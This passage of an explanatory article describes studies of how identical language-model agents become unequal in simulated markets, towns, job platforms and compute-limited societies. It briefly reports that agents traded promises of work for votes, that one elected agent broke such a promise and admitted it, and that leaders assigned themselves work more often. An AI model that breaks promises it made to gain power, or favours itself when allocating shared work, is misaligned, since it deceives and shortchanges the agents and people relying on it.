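Treating correlated trades as independent exaggerates how quickly the copies' wealth diverges and underestimates the chance that they all go broke together. Correlation also makes pooling budgets less protective. At a correlation of 0.5, a pool of ten agents has 55 per cent of a single agent's variance, compared with 10 per cent if the trades were independent.

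Using different models may not solve the problem. Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of each decision that the gap between an asset's price and its true value did not explain. Even in an unlimited mix of such models, about half of a single model's variance in this unexplained part would remain. The unexplained parts were more strongly correlated between more capable models, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

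In a closed betting pool, money moves between copies only when their bets differ. Strong clustering of bets can therefore keep their balances equal for a long time, as in the two runs of Qian's market that ended level. But under all-or-nothing rules, the rare round when one copy bets differently can decide who has the money from then on.

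## A simulated town with a fixed money supply

In a 2026 experiment, researchers placed 100 language-model agents in a simulation built on the real geography of the lakeside district of Pokhara, a tourist city in Nepal. The district had 762 businesses. The agents earned wages, ran businesses, set prices and shopped, and all the agents in a run used the same model. They could keep their money, unlike the agents in Qian's betting market, who had to stake their whole balance every round. Simulated tourists also shopped in the district, and the researchers varied how often tourists arrived.

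Money could move between accounts but could not appear or vanish. One program checked this as the simulation ran, and a second calculation rebuilt each agent's wealth from its own transactions. The researchers accepted 91 runs and excluded seven.

The agents started with different amounts of money and different stakes in the town's businesses, so the experiment can show whether the effects of an unequal start fade, but not whether equal agents become unequal. Those effects eventually fade in the one-coin game, but not under condensation.

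### How long the starting order lasts

The researchers compared the agents' wealth rankings at the start and the end using a rank correlation, where 1 means the order did not change and 0 means the starting order does not predict the final one. They also divided the agents into fifths by wealth and counted how many had moved to a different fifth. If starting wealth had no bearing on final wealth, about 80 per cent would have moved.

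| Simulated weeks | Runs | Rank correlation with starting wealth | Agents in a different fifth | Gini coefficient | Share of the richest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.964 | 21% | 0.672 | 57.7% |
| 12 | 4 | 0.832 | 45% | 0.654 | 54.1% |
| 26 | 1 | 0.752 | 46% | 0.643 | 51.2% |

Pokhara's hierarchy slowly loosens in the longer runs, but it looks fixed over a week or two, which is as long as most simulations of agent societies last. Wealth also shows no sign of condensation. In the 26-week run, the Gini coefficient rose quickly at first, then drifted down and levelled off around week 16. If wealth had been condensing to one agent, the coefficient would have kept climbing towards 0.99, the maximum for 100 agents.

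The correlation also seems to fall more slowly over time. If it had kept falling at the rate of the first two weeks, it would have been about 0.62 after 26 weeks instead of 0.75. The 26-week result comes from a single run, which is too little to tell whether the starting order would eventually disappear. The 12-week result is firmer because all four of those runs had a lower correlation than any of the nine short runs.

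Turnover was slow partly because the agents had a lot of money compared with what they bought. In two weeks, each made about 11 successful purchases of roughly 180 rupees. The median agent had about 24,000 rupees, enough for more than 130 such purchases. Large budgets also slow turnover in the one-coin game, even though its agents pay whenever they can.

### Grants that agents kept

After one simulated day, the researchers gave 20 randomly chosen agents 5,000 rupees each, about a fifth of the median agent's wealth. Thirteen days later, the recipients still had 96.7 per cent of the money. Two separate estimates put their extra spending at 3 to 4 per cent of the grant, too little to distinguish from zero.

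The researchers conclude that the agents earn money and hold on to it, but thirteen days is a short time to test this. An agent that planned to spread the grant evenly over a year would have spent 3.6 per cent of it by then, and one building a precautionary reserve might have spent even less.

The agents spent much of what they earned. In the runs with the fewest tourists, businesses paid about 260,000 rupees in wages and took in about 202,000 from customers other than tourists. If those customers were the agents, they spent roughly three quarters of their wages. They seem to have spent at a fairly steady level, even when they had extra cash.

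### Tourist money stays with the businesses

The researchers also varied tourist arrivals from one every two hours to six an hour. The table compares the two extremes over two weeks, in rupees. The last two rows were calculated by subtraction from the published figures.

| | Fewest tourists | Most tourists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tourist spending | 87,639 | 1,133,633 | 12.9 |
| Business revenue | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
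| Wages paid to agents | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Wages as a share of revenue | 0.90 | 0.20 | – |
| Revenue left after wages | 28,981 | 1,069,548 | 37 |
| Revenue from other customers | 201,731 | 203,374 | 1.01 |

Revenue rose because 458 businesses made sales instead of 304, and the average one sold about three times as much. Less than 1 per cent of the extra revenue went into wages. The agents' income did not rise, so they bought no more than before, and the tourists' money did not circulate any further.

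Prices did not respond to demand either. The town's menus listed 3,981 items, and agents changed the prices of only about a dozen per run, no matter how many tourists came.

The extra million rupees also did not change inequality among agents. Their Gini coefficient was 0.671 at both extremes, and median wealth rose by only 3 per cent. A platform that tracked only its agents' personal balances would therefore miss the largest build-up of money in this economy. To find out who benefits from it, the platform would have to count each business's money as its owner's.

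The fall in the wage share reflects the design of the simulation at least as much as the agents' choices. Owners had no incentive to raise wages when business was good. The researchers say such a system concentrates windfalls at firms by design, whichever model runs the agents. They suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages when a shift sells out, but did not test this. Agents could change prices and did so about 18 times per run, but menu prices were also sticky by design, and the researchers have not separated the effect of the design from that of the agents' choices.

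### Changing the model and removing memory

In nine matched pairs of runs, the researchers replaced the main model, Qwen3.8-27B, with gpt-oss-20b and kept everything else the same. The Gini coefficient rose by 5.8 per cent, to about 0.71, and median wealth fell by 22.9 per cent. Turnover also increased, with 62 per cent more agents moving to a different fifth. Each change went in the same direction in all nine pairs, which would happen by chance once in 256 times.

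The new model may have had different spending habits, but its economic actions also failed more than twice as often as Qwen's, and 27 per cent of its calls hit the limit on output length, compared with 15 per cent for Qwen. Some of the added inequality and turnover could come from failed purchases or lost turns.

Removing the agents' tools for writing, searching and reflecting on memories had no detectable effect on the Gini coefficient, which rose by 0.4 per cent, well within the range of chance. But this comparison had only six pairs of runs, so the statistical test could detect an effect only if all six pairs changed in the same direction.

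Both models also wasted turns inviting other agents to talk. This was the second most common action, and it failed at least 94 per cent of the time, mostly because the simulation capped the number of conversations an agent could join. The agents kept trying despite thousands of error messages explaining the cap. They could have used those turns to buy and sell, so idle money in Pokhara is not always a sign of caution.

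### Do language models hoard?

Language models tend to recommend saving when people ask them for financial advice. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) simulated people who followed GPT-5.2's advice on spending and investing throughout their lives. A standard economic model could reproduce the advice only by assuming that people value spending next year about 3 per cent more than spending now. Economists usually assume that people prefer to spend now. When the researchers replaced ordinary people's questions with a detailed prompt about lifetime planning, the implied preference shifted slightly towards spending now.

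Models can also predict, to some extent, how real households use extra money. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on predicting the behaviour of American households, including their spending after tax rebates and stimulus payments. On the tasks about responses to policies and shocks, the best model's numerical errors were 13.6 per cent smaller than those of a forecast that households would not react. The best open-weight model overall was Qwen3.6-27B, an earlier model in the series used for Pokhara. An agent that can predict how households spend may not use that knowledge when it runs a household itself.

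When models do make the spending decisions, the results vary widely, and the same model can hoard money under one setup and spend it under another. In *S²-MAS*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two models to make financial decisions for simulated Chinese households, then tested how they responded to a tax cut worth about 229 yuan. When both models received advice from a calculation of the rational choice, the smaller one kept about 92 per cent of the gain as cash, while the larger one spent slightly more than the full gain. Under different economic assumptions and without the advice, the smaller model spent more than twice the gain, and the larger one cut its spending by about 900 yuan.

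Copies of a single model can differ as well. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) reports experiments in which agents could choose not to stake any money. In one, six of eight copies of GPT-5.6 Sol never staked any and ended with what they had started with. The other two gained about 7 and 8 per cent. All eight copies of Opus 5.5 staked money and gained 19.6 per cent on average. But in a later experiment, two of eight copies of Opus 5.5 never staked anything, so the tendency to stake nothing also depends on the setting.

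### When some agents spend less than others

The one-coin game assumes that agents with money always pay when their turn comes. Suppose instead that an agent pays only a fraction s of the time, and let a be the average number of payments each agent receives per round. Balancing moves up and down between wealth levels, as before, gives

a × pₖ = s × pₖ₊₁

Each wealth level is therefore a/s times as likely as the one below it, and the agent's average balance is

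a/(s − a)

If every agent holds back equally, a falls in proportion to s and the ratio a/s stays the same. The money settles more slowly but into the same distribution, so equally cautious copies would end up as unequal as copies that always pay.

Differences in caution have a far larger effect. The table shows the outcome when the mean balance is ten units and the cautious agents pay half the time.

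| Cautious agents | Average balance of a cautious agent | Average balance of the others | Money held by cautious agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | – | 100% |
| Half of them | 19.1 | 0.9 | 95% |
| One in a population of 1,000 | about 9,000 | about 1 | 90% |

In the last row, a small difference in behaviour produces condensation. The cautious agent is as likely as any other to receive each payment but makes only half as many. It keeps gaining money until half of the other agents are broke, because it then receives payments only as fast as it makes them.

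This assumes that thrifty agents earn no less than others, which would be false if agents had to buy compute to get work. If the assumption holds, an economy that mixes thrifty and free-spending models could become far more unequal than one that uses either alone. The comparison of models in Pokhara used one model at a time, so it did not test such a mixture.

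## Markets where past success brings more business

Buyers in a real market usually choose sellers by ratings, sales records or lists of popular sellers, rather than at random as in the one-coin game. An agent that sells well early therefore gets more chances to sell later. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage. It can make identical sellers very unequal even if every price is fair and no seller makes a bet.

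### An urn with two sellers

The simplest model of cumulative advantage is Pólya's urn. Two identical sellers start with one ball each in an urn. Each buyer draws a ball at random, buys from the seller it belongs to, and puts it back along with another ball for the same seller. A seller's chance of making the next sale is therefore its share of the balls.

If A makes the first sale, it has two of the three balls, so its chance of making the second sale is 2/3. The chance that A makes both sales is therefore 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The same is true of B, which leaves a chance of 1/3 that they make one sale each. If buyers flipped a coin instead, the chance of an even split would be 1/2. After 100 sales, A is equally likely to have made any number of them from 0 to 100.

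The shares eventually settle, because each new ball changes them less as the urn fills up. The 1,000th sale can change a seller's share by only a tenth of a percentage point. But A's final share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. A and B start equal, so each has the same chance of becoming the leader, but on average the leader ends up with 75 per cent of the sales, and in one market out of five it gets more than 90 per cent.

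The first few sales matter most. If A makes the first sale, it has a 75 per cent chance of finishing ahead, and if it makes the first three, the chance is 94 per cent. If each seller started with ten balls, early luck would matter less, and A's final share would be between 39 and 61 per cent about two thirds of the time. A platform could have a similar effect by giving new agents a default rating that their first few sales barely change.

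With many sellers, every division of the sales is equally likely, so sales end up as unequal as money in the one-coin game, with the top ten per cent of sellers making about 33 per cent of all sales. But unlike that game, an urn market settles near one division and stays there, so the early leaders stay ahead.

### When the leader's advantage is stronger

Buyers may favour the leader more or less strongly than in Pólya's urn. In a general version of the rule, a seller with x balls has a chance of making the next sale proportional to xᵝ. If β is 1, this is the original urn. If β is less than 1, the sellers' shares even out over time. If β is more than 1, a single seller eventually makes every sale (condensation).

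Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, used this rule to describe how language-model agents work together. Groups of 8 to 512 agents with the same model, prompt and tools solved tasks by building on one another's ideas. Ideas that had attracted attention attracted more, and this effect was stronger in larger groups. In large groups, the most active tenth of the participating agents did up to 34 per cent of the work, close to the 33 per cent in the basic urn. Venkatesh and Cui measured effort, not income, so the busiest agents did not necessarily gain anything.

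Forgetting old sales can make concentration worse, even if it is meant to weaken an early lead. Suppose two sellers share an urn of 100 balls, and each new sale adds one ball and removes another at random. Their shares then wander, without settling at a level in between, until one seller has no balls left and can never make another sale. If each starts with 50 balls, this takes about 7,000 sales on average. A platform that counts only recent sales therefore has to give agents with no recent sales some chance of being chosen.

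### A simulated job market

Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, built a simulated market called AI-Work, which resembles freelance platforms such as Upwork. In each round, an agent either trains in one skill or bids for up to five jobs, listed in order of preference. The platform scores each bid using the agent's reputation for that type of work, q, and its price as a fraction of the client's budget, x:

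score = q^0.6 × x^(−0.4)

For example, if an agent with a reputation of 0.8 asks for the full budget, a rival with a reputation of 0.4 can match its score only by asking for about 35 per cent. A good reputation therefore brings higher pay for each job as well as more jobs.

In AI-Work, the platform adds a small random amount to each bid's score and offers the job to the highest-scoring bidder. An agent with more offers than it can handle keeps the ones it prefers, and the others go to the next bidders. The random amount is normally so small that a bid with a 10 per cent higher score beats its rival about 99 per cent of the time, whereas in Pólya's urn a slightly better record brings only slightly more sales.

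Reputation depends on how well an agent has performed. For each type of work, the platform keeps a total of good evidence, r, and a total of bad evidence, s. When an agent's work earns a score y between 0 and 1, the totals change as follows:

r → λr + y

s → λs + (1 − y)

The agent's reputation is then

(r + Wa)/(r + s + W)

Here a is the recent average score of all agents on that type of work, and W is the weight of this average. An agent with no evidence of its own therefore gets the average reputation. λ determines how quickly old evidence fades. Chiu and colleagues set it to 0.85 in their test of identical agents, so a result keeps about 20 per cent of its original weight after ten more results.

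In that test, 100 agents chose their actions at random, and Chiu and colleagues combined the results of 20 runs. All the agents started with a skill of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and none used a language model, so the differences between them came from luck and from the market's response to it. When all jobs required the same skill, the market's Gini coefficient was 0.70. With 64 types of work, it was 0.24, because an agent that had fallen behind in one type could still lead in another.

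The lower figure may reflect little more than luck. If a platform ignored reputation and assigned jobs at random, the coefficient would also be 0.24 when agents averaged five or six jobs each. Part of the drop from 0.70 could come from a larger supply of work, because AI-Work normally lists four jobs of each type and adding types may have added jobs.

The top agents may also have changed over time, even with a coefficient of 0.70. Under AI-Work's standard rules, an agent that bids and wins nothing always receives some training, while a working agent has only a 10 per cent chance of learning from a job. Ten unsuccessful rounds of bidding for the same type of work raise an agent's skill from 0.40 to 0.79. The platform also publishes a test result after each training step, which improves the agent's reputation. Unsuccessful agents can therefore catch up quickly, which would be harder in a market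 where they had to pay for their own training.

### Agents that take many jobs at once

A program can take on more jobs at a time than a human freelancer because it can run many copies of itself at once. When Chiu and colleagues raised the limit from one job per agent per round to eight, the Gini coefficient rose sharply if there were few types of work and much less if there were many.

Suppose 100 agents compete for 80 jobs that all pay the same. If each agent can do one job, 80 agents have to work to fill them all, and the Gini coefficient for that round's income is 0.20. If each can do eight, ten agents can take all the jobs, and the coefficient can reach 0.90. With N agents, J jobs and a limit of ν jobs per agent, the highest possible coefficient is

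1 − J/(νN)

as long as the agents fill all the jobs. A low limit also helps in later rounds, because the agents that get the leftover work can build a reputation of their own.

Chiu and colleagues compare successful agents to software companies, which can copy their products at little cost and often come to dominate their markets. Carmakers can't do this as easily. An agent able to spend its profits on more copies of itself could also raise its own limit.

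### Differences in skill and prompts

AI-Work's other experiments used language models, and most compared non-identical agents. In one, eight different models competed with two simple programs. GPT-OSS-120B won 15.0 per cent of the market on average and Llama 4 Maverick won 3.7 per cent. This gap may be due to differences in ability, so it is not evidence that identical agents become unequal.

Another experiment comes closer to testing this. Half the agents had a prompt that told them to assess their own skills, study their rivals and plan ahead, while the other half had a standard prompt for step-by-step reasoning. In markets with 64 agents and four types of work, the first group earned an average of $351 per agent and the second earned $288. If every agent had earned its group's average, the Gini coefficient would have been 0.05. The actual coefficient was 0.66, so most of the inequality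 was between agents with the same prompt.

More types of work helped here too, and the coefficient was 0.57 with 16 types. It was lower in small markets, at 0.50 with eight agents and four types, partly because the coefficient cannot exceed 0.875 with that many agents. Each result is an average of only five runs.

### Buyers that follow the crowd

In AI-Work, a fixed formula chooses the sellers. Language-model buyers may favour popular sellers even without such a rule. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adapting Music Lab, a 2006 experiment by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts. In the original, people chose from 48 unfamiliar songs, and some could see how often others had downloaded each one.

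Hashemi and colleagues ran the new version with 13 language models, one model at a time, and 168,480 agents in total. Each agent had its own age, gender, country and musical tastes. It saw the titles of 48 new songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents had no information about earlier choices. Under weak influence, agents saw how many recommendations each song had already received. Under strong influence, the list also put the most recommended songs at the top. For each model, the researchers ran eight separate groups of 720 agents under each kind of influence, and every group started with no recommendations.

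The mean Gini coefficient for the songs' shares of recommendations was 0.446 without social information, 0.706 under weak influence and 0.794 under strong influence. The table compares the increases with those in the original experiment. Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer.

| Choosers | Gini coefficient without social information | Increase under weak influence | Increase under strong influence |
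|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 models | 0.446 | 0.260 | 0.348 |
| Five reasoning models | 0.528 | 0.129 | 0.194 |
| Eight other models | 0.395 | 0.342 | 0.443 |
| People | 0.187 | 0.153 | 0.311 |

On average, social information increased inequality more among the models than among people, but the increase was smaller for reasoning models than for people. Without seeing any counts, the models also concentrated their choices much more than people did. Copies of one model tend to choose the same titles, much as the copies in Qian's experiment crowded onto the same positions.

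The Gini coefficients reflect both luck and differences in the songs' appeal. Comparing separate groups that used the same model isolates luck, because those groups chose from the same songs. Under strong influence, a song's share differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between two such groups, more than the average song's entire share of 2.1 per cent. Without social information, the difference was 0.3 points.

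As in Pólya's urn, the first few choices had a lasting effect. For all 13 models, under strong social influence, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted the songs' later shares better than the songs' popularity without social information did. With Gemma 3 4B, the correlation between the early and later shares was 0.998.

People corrected early mistakes better than the models did. In 15 of the 16 human groups, the second half of the choices matched the songs' underlying appeal better than the first half did. Under strong influence, the average change among the models was close to zero.

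The comparison with people is rough because people listened to songs and downloaded them, while the models read lyrics and made recommendations. People also tended to choose songs near the top of a list even when the order was random, which probably explains part of their large increase under strong influence. Newer models may follow the crowd less than these 13 did, because models that scored higher on a general ability test were less affected.

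The songs didn't earn money, but in an agent economy where each choice was a purchase, the same effect could leave agents selling equally good services with very different incomes because of what the first few buyers happened to choose.

### When the favourite is full

Prices and limited capacity can work against an early lead. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulates a freight market in which 50 language-model agents chose among 20 carriers every day for 30 days. The carriers differed in price, reliability and capacity, so the study tests how buyers behave, not whether identical sellers stay equal.

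On the first day, up to 38 of the 50 buyers sent their request to the same carrier, although they had not seen one another's choices. Even the largest carrier could take only about four average loads a day, so most of the work had to go elsewhere. A carrier's price also rose when it had more requests than it could handle. If requests reached three times its capacity, for instance, it charged 20 per cent more the next day. Buyers then tried cheap carriers that had no ratings yet, and within 30 days those carriers' ratings came close to their true quality.

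Showing buyers how much capacity each carrier had left reduced concentration by a third and doubled the buyers' gains. Ezaki and colleagues found no clear effect from displaying popularity, shuffling the list of carriers or using a mix of models from different companies. Replacing the ratings with the carriers' true reliability did not reduce concentration either.

Hiding popularity may therefore help only if buyers are copying one another. Hiding it removed much of the inequality in the song experiment, but the freight buyers preferred the same carrier even without seeing popularity figures. Shorter lists are a better remedy for shared preferences. If each buyer sees a random three of the 20 carriers, a given carrier appears on only 15 per cent of the lists, so buyers can't all choose it. Concentration rose steeply with GPT and Gemini buyers once the lists had more than about ten carriers,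 but stayed about the same at every length with Claude buyers.

Sales can also become concentrated even when reputation has little effect. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had four copies of GPT-5.1 sell expert services to four other copies, which could not judge what service they needed. Over 16 rounds, sales were much more concentrated among a few sellers than in a similar experiment with people. Letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds had only small and inconsistent effects on the sellers' honesty. The buyers mainly looked for low prices, so they may have chosen the same cheap seller, which could lose its lead as soon as a rival charged less.

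### Reserving some work for other agents

To prevent a monopoly, Chiu and colleagues suggest giving agents with low reputations a better chance of being matched with jobs. They did not test this, but the two-seller urn gives an idea of how much help would be needed. Suppose the platform ignores past sales for a fraction ε of buyers and sends each of them to a random seller. The sellers' shares of total sales then always even out in the end. If n is the number of sales so far, the expected gap between the shares shrinks roughly in proportion to

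n^(−ε)

If the platform assigns 10 per cent of buyers at random, total sales must grow about a thousandfold to halve the gap. If it assigns half of them at random, total sales must grow only fourfold. Assigning a small share of buyers at random would therefore do little for agents already far behind, and it works best if the platform introduces it before any agent has built up a long record.

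## Agents that must earn their own compute

In the AI-Work job market, an agent that wins no work can keep bidding and training for free. Real agents use compute even when they earn nothing. If an agent must pay for that compute from its own balance, every decision costs it money, even the decision to do nothing. This money leaves the economy instead of passing to another agent, so the total shrinks unless agents earn enough from outsiders to replace it. An agent that runs out of money stops running, so it can't wait for a lucky payment as a broke agent in the one-coin game can.

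### Equal costs make copies less equal

Running costs raise the Gini coefficient even if every agent pays the same. Suppose six copies hold 38 units each on average, and luck has left an average gap of 2 units between pairs of balances. The coefficient is 2/(2 × 38), or 0.026. If each copy then spends 30 units on compute, the gap is still 2 units but the mean is only 8, so the coefficient is 0.125. In general, if each agent pays c out of a mean balance of m, and nobody runs out, the coefficient changes from G to

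G × m/(m − c)

Equal income from outside has the opposite effect, because it raises the mean and leaves the gaps unchanged.

So far, agents have struggled to earn that income. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) put six agents online with real budgets and no assigned task. Early on, the software woke an agent every five minutes, and the agent spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. The agents began with a fixed balance of $600, but none earned enough to keep going, so the researchers switched to an allowance of $15 a day. One agent finally sold a book of its essays for $5 on day 85.

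The agents that Bottleneck Labs told to make money spent only $360 on anything besides compute. Almost all of them slept most of the time, which saved compute but didn't bring in any money. One slept for more than 40 hours without a break.

### Six copies and three tasks a day

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, tested what agents do when they must earn their own compute. They ran 24 simulated worlds for up to 25 days, half with GPT models and half with DeepSeek. Each world had six agents that started out identical. Every agent began with 38 units of energy and used 3 units a day to stay active, plus 0.08 units for each call to its model. An agent stopped permanently when its energy reached zero.

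New energy came only from solving cybersecurity puzzles. Each solution was a hidden string, so a program could verify it. Three puzzles appeared each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and only the agent assigned to a puzzle could work on it. Agents could also send messages, transfer energy, vote and stand for office. Their instructions included no economic strategy.

The main comparison used 12 of these worlds. In six, the agents elected a leader who assigned the day's puzzles. In the other six, they held the same elections, but the program assigned the puzzles at random.

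Most of these agents slowly used up their units. Based on the published totals, each agent made about 23 model calls per day. These calls cost 1.9 units, almost 40 per cent of its daily cost of 4.9 units. At that rate, 38 units last about eight days without income, and the agents stayed active for 11 days on average. They solved 62 puzzles worth 944 units, which covered about a quarter of their costs.

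The three puzzles available each day were worth 70 units, enough to support 14 agents, but the agents solved only about five puzzles per world. The totals imply that at least 54 of the 62 puzzles solved were the easiest kind. In a closed exchange model, the amount of money is fixed and only its distribution changes. Here, the amount of energy depended on how well the agents worked, so a more capable model might have kept all six copies running.

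### Rescues, loans and promises

Agents in the 12 worlds made 86 transfers, although two worlds had none. The average transfer was 1.6 units, about a third of an agent's daily costs. In 34 cases, the recipient did not have enough to pay the next daily charge. The transfer covered the shortfall in 32 of these cases, and in 30 the recipient was still active afterwards.

Zhang and Shang checked the agents' messages against the record of what happened. They counted a transfer as a loan only if the agents described it as a debt and the borrower returned energy within a day. They counted a promise of work as broken only if the candidate won, assigned that day's puzzles and withheld the promised one from an agent that had met the conditions.

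| Event, total over six worlds | Leader assigns work | Leader is a figurehead |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers | 52 | 34 |
| Loans repaid | 13 | 5 |
| Promises of work | 10 | 0 |
| Promises kept | 4 | 0 |
| Promises clearly broken | 1 | 0 |
| Votes exchanged for work | 3 | 0 |

No balance could go below zero, so the loans stayed within the hard budget constraint. Each loan came out of another agent's energy, so lending could delay a shortage but not reduce the total energy needed to run the group.

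Agents promised work only when the leader could provide it. One candidate offered another agent a puzzle and first choice of category in return for its support. After winning, the candidate gave the three puzzles to others, and later admitted, "I made you a promise and I broke it."

Zhang and Shang also ran one world without any puzzles, where the agents sent 83 messages and made no transfers. They conclude that communication and the ability to make transfers were not enough to start an economy in that world. But those agents stopped because they reached a separate limit on model calls while they still had energy, so a gift of energy would probably not have kept any of them running.

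### When an elected agent controls the work

Letting the elected leader assign the puzzles increased inequality among the copies, but it also left fewer days without assigned work and shortened the longest periods of exclusion. The main measure of inequality averages two Gini coefficients over time, one for the number of puzzles each agent has received and one for its current energy. The table shows how much each result changed when the leader had real control.

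| Change when the leader assigns work | GPT | DeepSeek | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined inequality | +0.122 | +0.047 | +0.085 |
| Gini coefficient of puzzles received | +0.015 | +0.025 | +0.020 |
| Gini coefficient of energy | +0.230 | +0.069 | +0.149 |
| Days when work went unassigned | −3.3 | −2.0 | −2.7 |
| Longest exclusion from work, in days | −1.3 | −1.7 | −1.5 |

The longest exclusion fell from an average of 5.7 days to 4.2. Leaders also assigned themselves work more often than the random program assigned it to figureheads, so they seem to have favoured themselves and rotated the remaining work among the others.

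Nearly all the added inequality was in energy. The number of puzzles per agent hardly became more unequal, but that count doesn't show any advantage a leader gains by choosing which puzzle to take, because it treats an easy puzzle and a hopeless one alike. The energy measure also depends on survival, since stopped agents count as having zero energy. A world with one survivor therefore has a coefficient of 0.833, the maximum for six agents, even if the survivor has only enough energy for another day.

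The agents started identical and the elections were the same, so the difference between the two groups of worlds comes from the leader's authority. Chance still influenced which copy gained that authority and how unequal the agents became under random assignment. Leadership still changed hands, but the most frequent leader held office 55 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent when the office had no power. An equal rotation would put each agent in office 17 per cent of the time.

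The result is clear, but the evidence for it is fairly thin, with only three worlds for each combination of model and rule. Of the 400 possible ways to shuffle the worlds' labels, 2.5 per cent would show an effect at least this large, which only just meets the standard Zhang and Shang set in advance.

In four further worlds, agents could continue regardless of their energy balances. All of them lasted the full 25 days, and transfers fell from 41 in the matching worlds to 1. Agents still competed for work, with 36 promises of work and 89 contested elections. On half the days, the leader gave work to agents that had already received more than those left out, compared with about 15 per cent of days in the matching worlds. Guaranteed survival therefore did not lead agents to share work more evenly. The longest exclusion also rose by 3.75 days, partly because agents survived longer and so had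 more time to be excluded.

Almost all of the fall in transfers came from the GPT worlds, and all of the rise in promises came from the DeepSeek worlds. The two model families behaved differently, so copies of another model might neither rescue one another nor trade votes for work.

### Other ways to hold authority

An allocator can cause inequality even if it can't give itself anything. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 language models take turns assigning tasks to a group of 12 smaller models with different abilities. All 20 spread the tasks less evenly than random assignment did, with Gini coefficients for the number of tasks between 0.36 and 0.59, compared with 0.18. The inequality arose because the allocators preferred agents that solved more tasks at lower cost, and all 20 got more correct answers for the money than random assignment did.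 In Zhang and Shang's worlds, by contrast, the agents began with equal ability and the allocator was competing for the same work.

Agents can also have a leader who doesn't control access. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, simulated groups that harvested a shared resource, which regrew unless they took too much. The agents elected a leader from candidates who proposed policies, but each agent still decided privately how much to take. Elected leadership raised the group's welfare by 55.4 per cent and its survival time by 128.6 per cent. Groups can therefore get at least some of the benefits of leadership without letting one agent decide who gets to earn.

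*A Society of Researchers* (2026) proposes that research agents compete for grants from a limited pool of compute. Their proposals would be reviewed, and a human would govern by deciding how to allocate the compute.

### Models that think more than they can afford

Differences in how much agents think can matter more than who assigns the work. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) ran five different models together for 30 rounds. Agents earned 200, 500 or 800 units of energy for correctly answering easy, medium or hard exam questions. Agents that correctly answered the same question shared the reward. An agent that ran out of energy stopped, but a donation could restart it.

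Each model call cost

0.015 × T × √S

where T is the number of tokens (pieces of text) generated and S is the model's size in billions of parameters. Each token therefore cost a 9-billion-parameter model 1.5 times as much as a 4-billion one.

Hansen and colleagues told the agents to maximise either their own energy (the competitive version) or the group's total (the cooperative version). The table shows averages over five runs. The token counts are estimates based on the published energy costs.

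| Model and size in billions | Tokens per round, competitive | Earned per unit spent, competitive | Rounds active, competitive | Earned per unit spent, cooperative | Rounds active, cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B, 4 | 4,200 | 1.39 | 30 | 0.71 | 23.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano, 4 | 3,500 | 1.13 | 30 | 0.91 | 30 |
| Qwen3.5, 4 | 4,700 | 1.42 | 30 | 0.86 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3, 8 | 7,800 | 0.55 | 14.0 | 0.45 | 19.2 |
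| Qwen3.5, 9 | 10,000 | 0.38 | 5.2 | 0.36 | 10.4 |

The two larger models failed mainly because they generated far more text, and their higher price per token raised their costs further. The two Qwen3.5 models make the best comparison because they belong to the same series. The larger one used more than twice as many tokens as the smaller one and earned back only 38 per cent of what it spent.

In another version, every token cost 0.015 units regardless of model size. This halved the price for the smallest models and cut it by two thirds for the largest, and no agent ran out of energy. According to the paper's abstract, larger models spent more than they gained even in this version, but the paper's results contradict this. The two larger models earned 1.74 and 1.51 units for each unit spent when competing.

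In the competitive version, lowering the token price changed each model's estimated token use by less than 6 per cent, although the agents' instructions stated the price. A designer therefore can't assume that charging for compute will make agents use less of it, and it may instead remove the agents that think at length.

Communication also used up much of the budget. Before each decision, agents recommended actions to one another. Removing this step in the competitive version halved the largest model's spending, and it stayed active for 15.6 rounds instead of 5.2. But agents also chose the same question more often, with 21 overlaps per run instead of 13, and so had to share more rewards.

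Cooperating agents donated freely, while competing agents never did. Most donations went to restarting the two larger models, which received 59 over the five runs. This kept the larger models active for longer but used up energy that the smaller ones needed, and none of the five earned as much as it spent. The largest model earned back only about 36 units for every 100 it used, so the group lost most of what it donated to that model. Rescuing agents that have run out of energy narrows the differences in survival, but it can leave the whole group with less energy if the rescued agents keep losing it.

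These agents were not identical, and the inequality came mainly from differences in ability, if ability includes thinking no more than a task is worth. Chance mattered less. The results cover only five models, and the two larger ones were both from the Qwen family, so they don't show that large models generally waste compute.

### Hiring, reputation and removal

In *When Agent Markets Arrive*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built a fuller economy called Diagon, in which agents hire one another. Its 25 agents came from five model families and had five kinds of skill, but each started with $1. Every round, each agent received two tasks from outside clients and had to offer both to the market. Other agents submitted sealed bids, and the agent offering the task chose a winner. The winner then paid for the compute needed to do the work.

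The hiring agent then judged the result and paid between 50 and 100 per cent of the bid. Both agents' records showed this percentage, so paying less than the full bid could damage either agent's reputation. Every six rounds, the market removed the poorest agent and added a copy of the richest. The copy got the removed agent's remaining money and started without a reputation.

Liu and colleagues compared the market with a version in which agents did their own tasks. Both ran for 24 rounds.

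| | Market | Agents do their own tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average final wealth | $166.0 | $50.5 |
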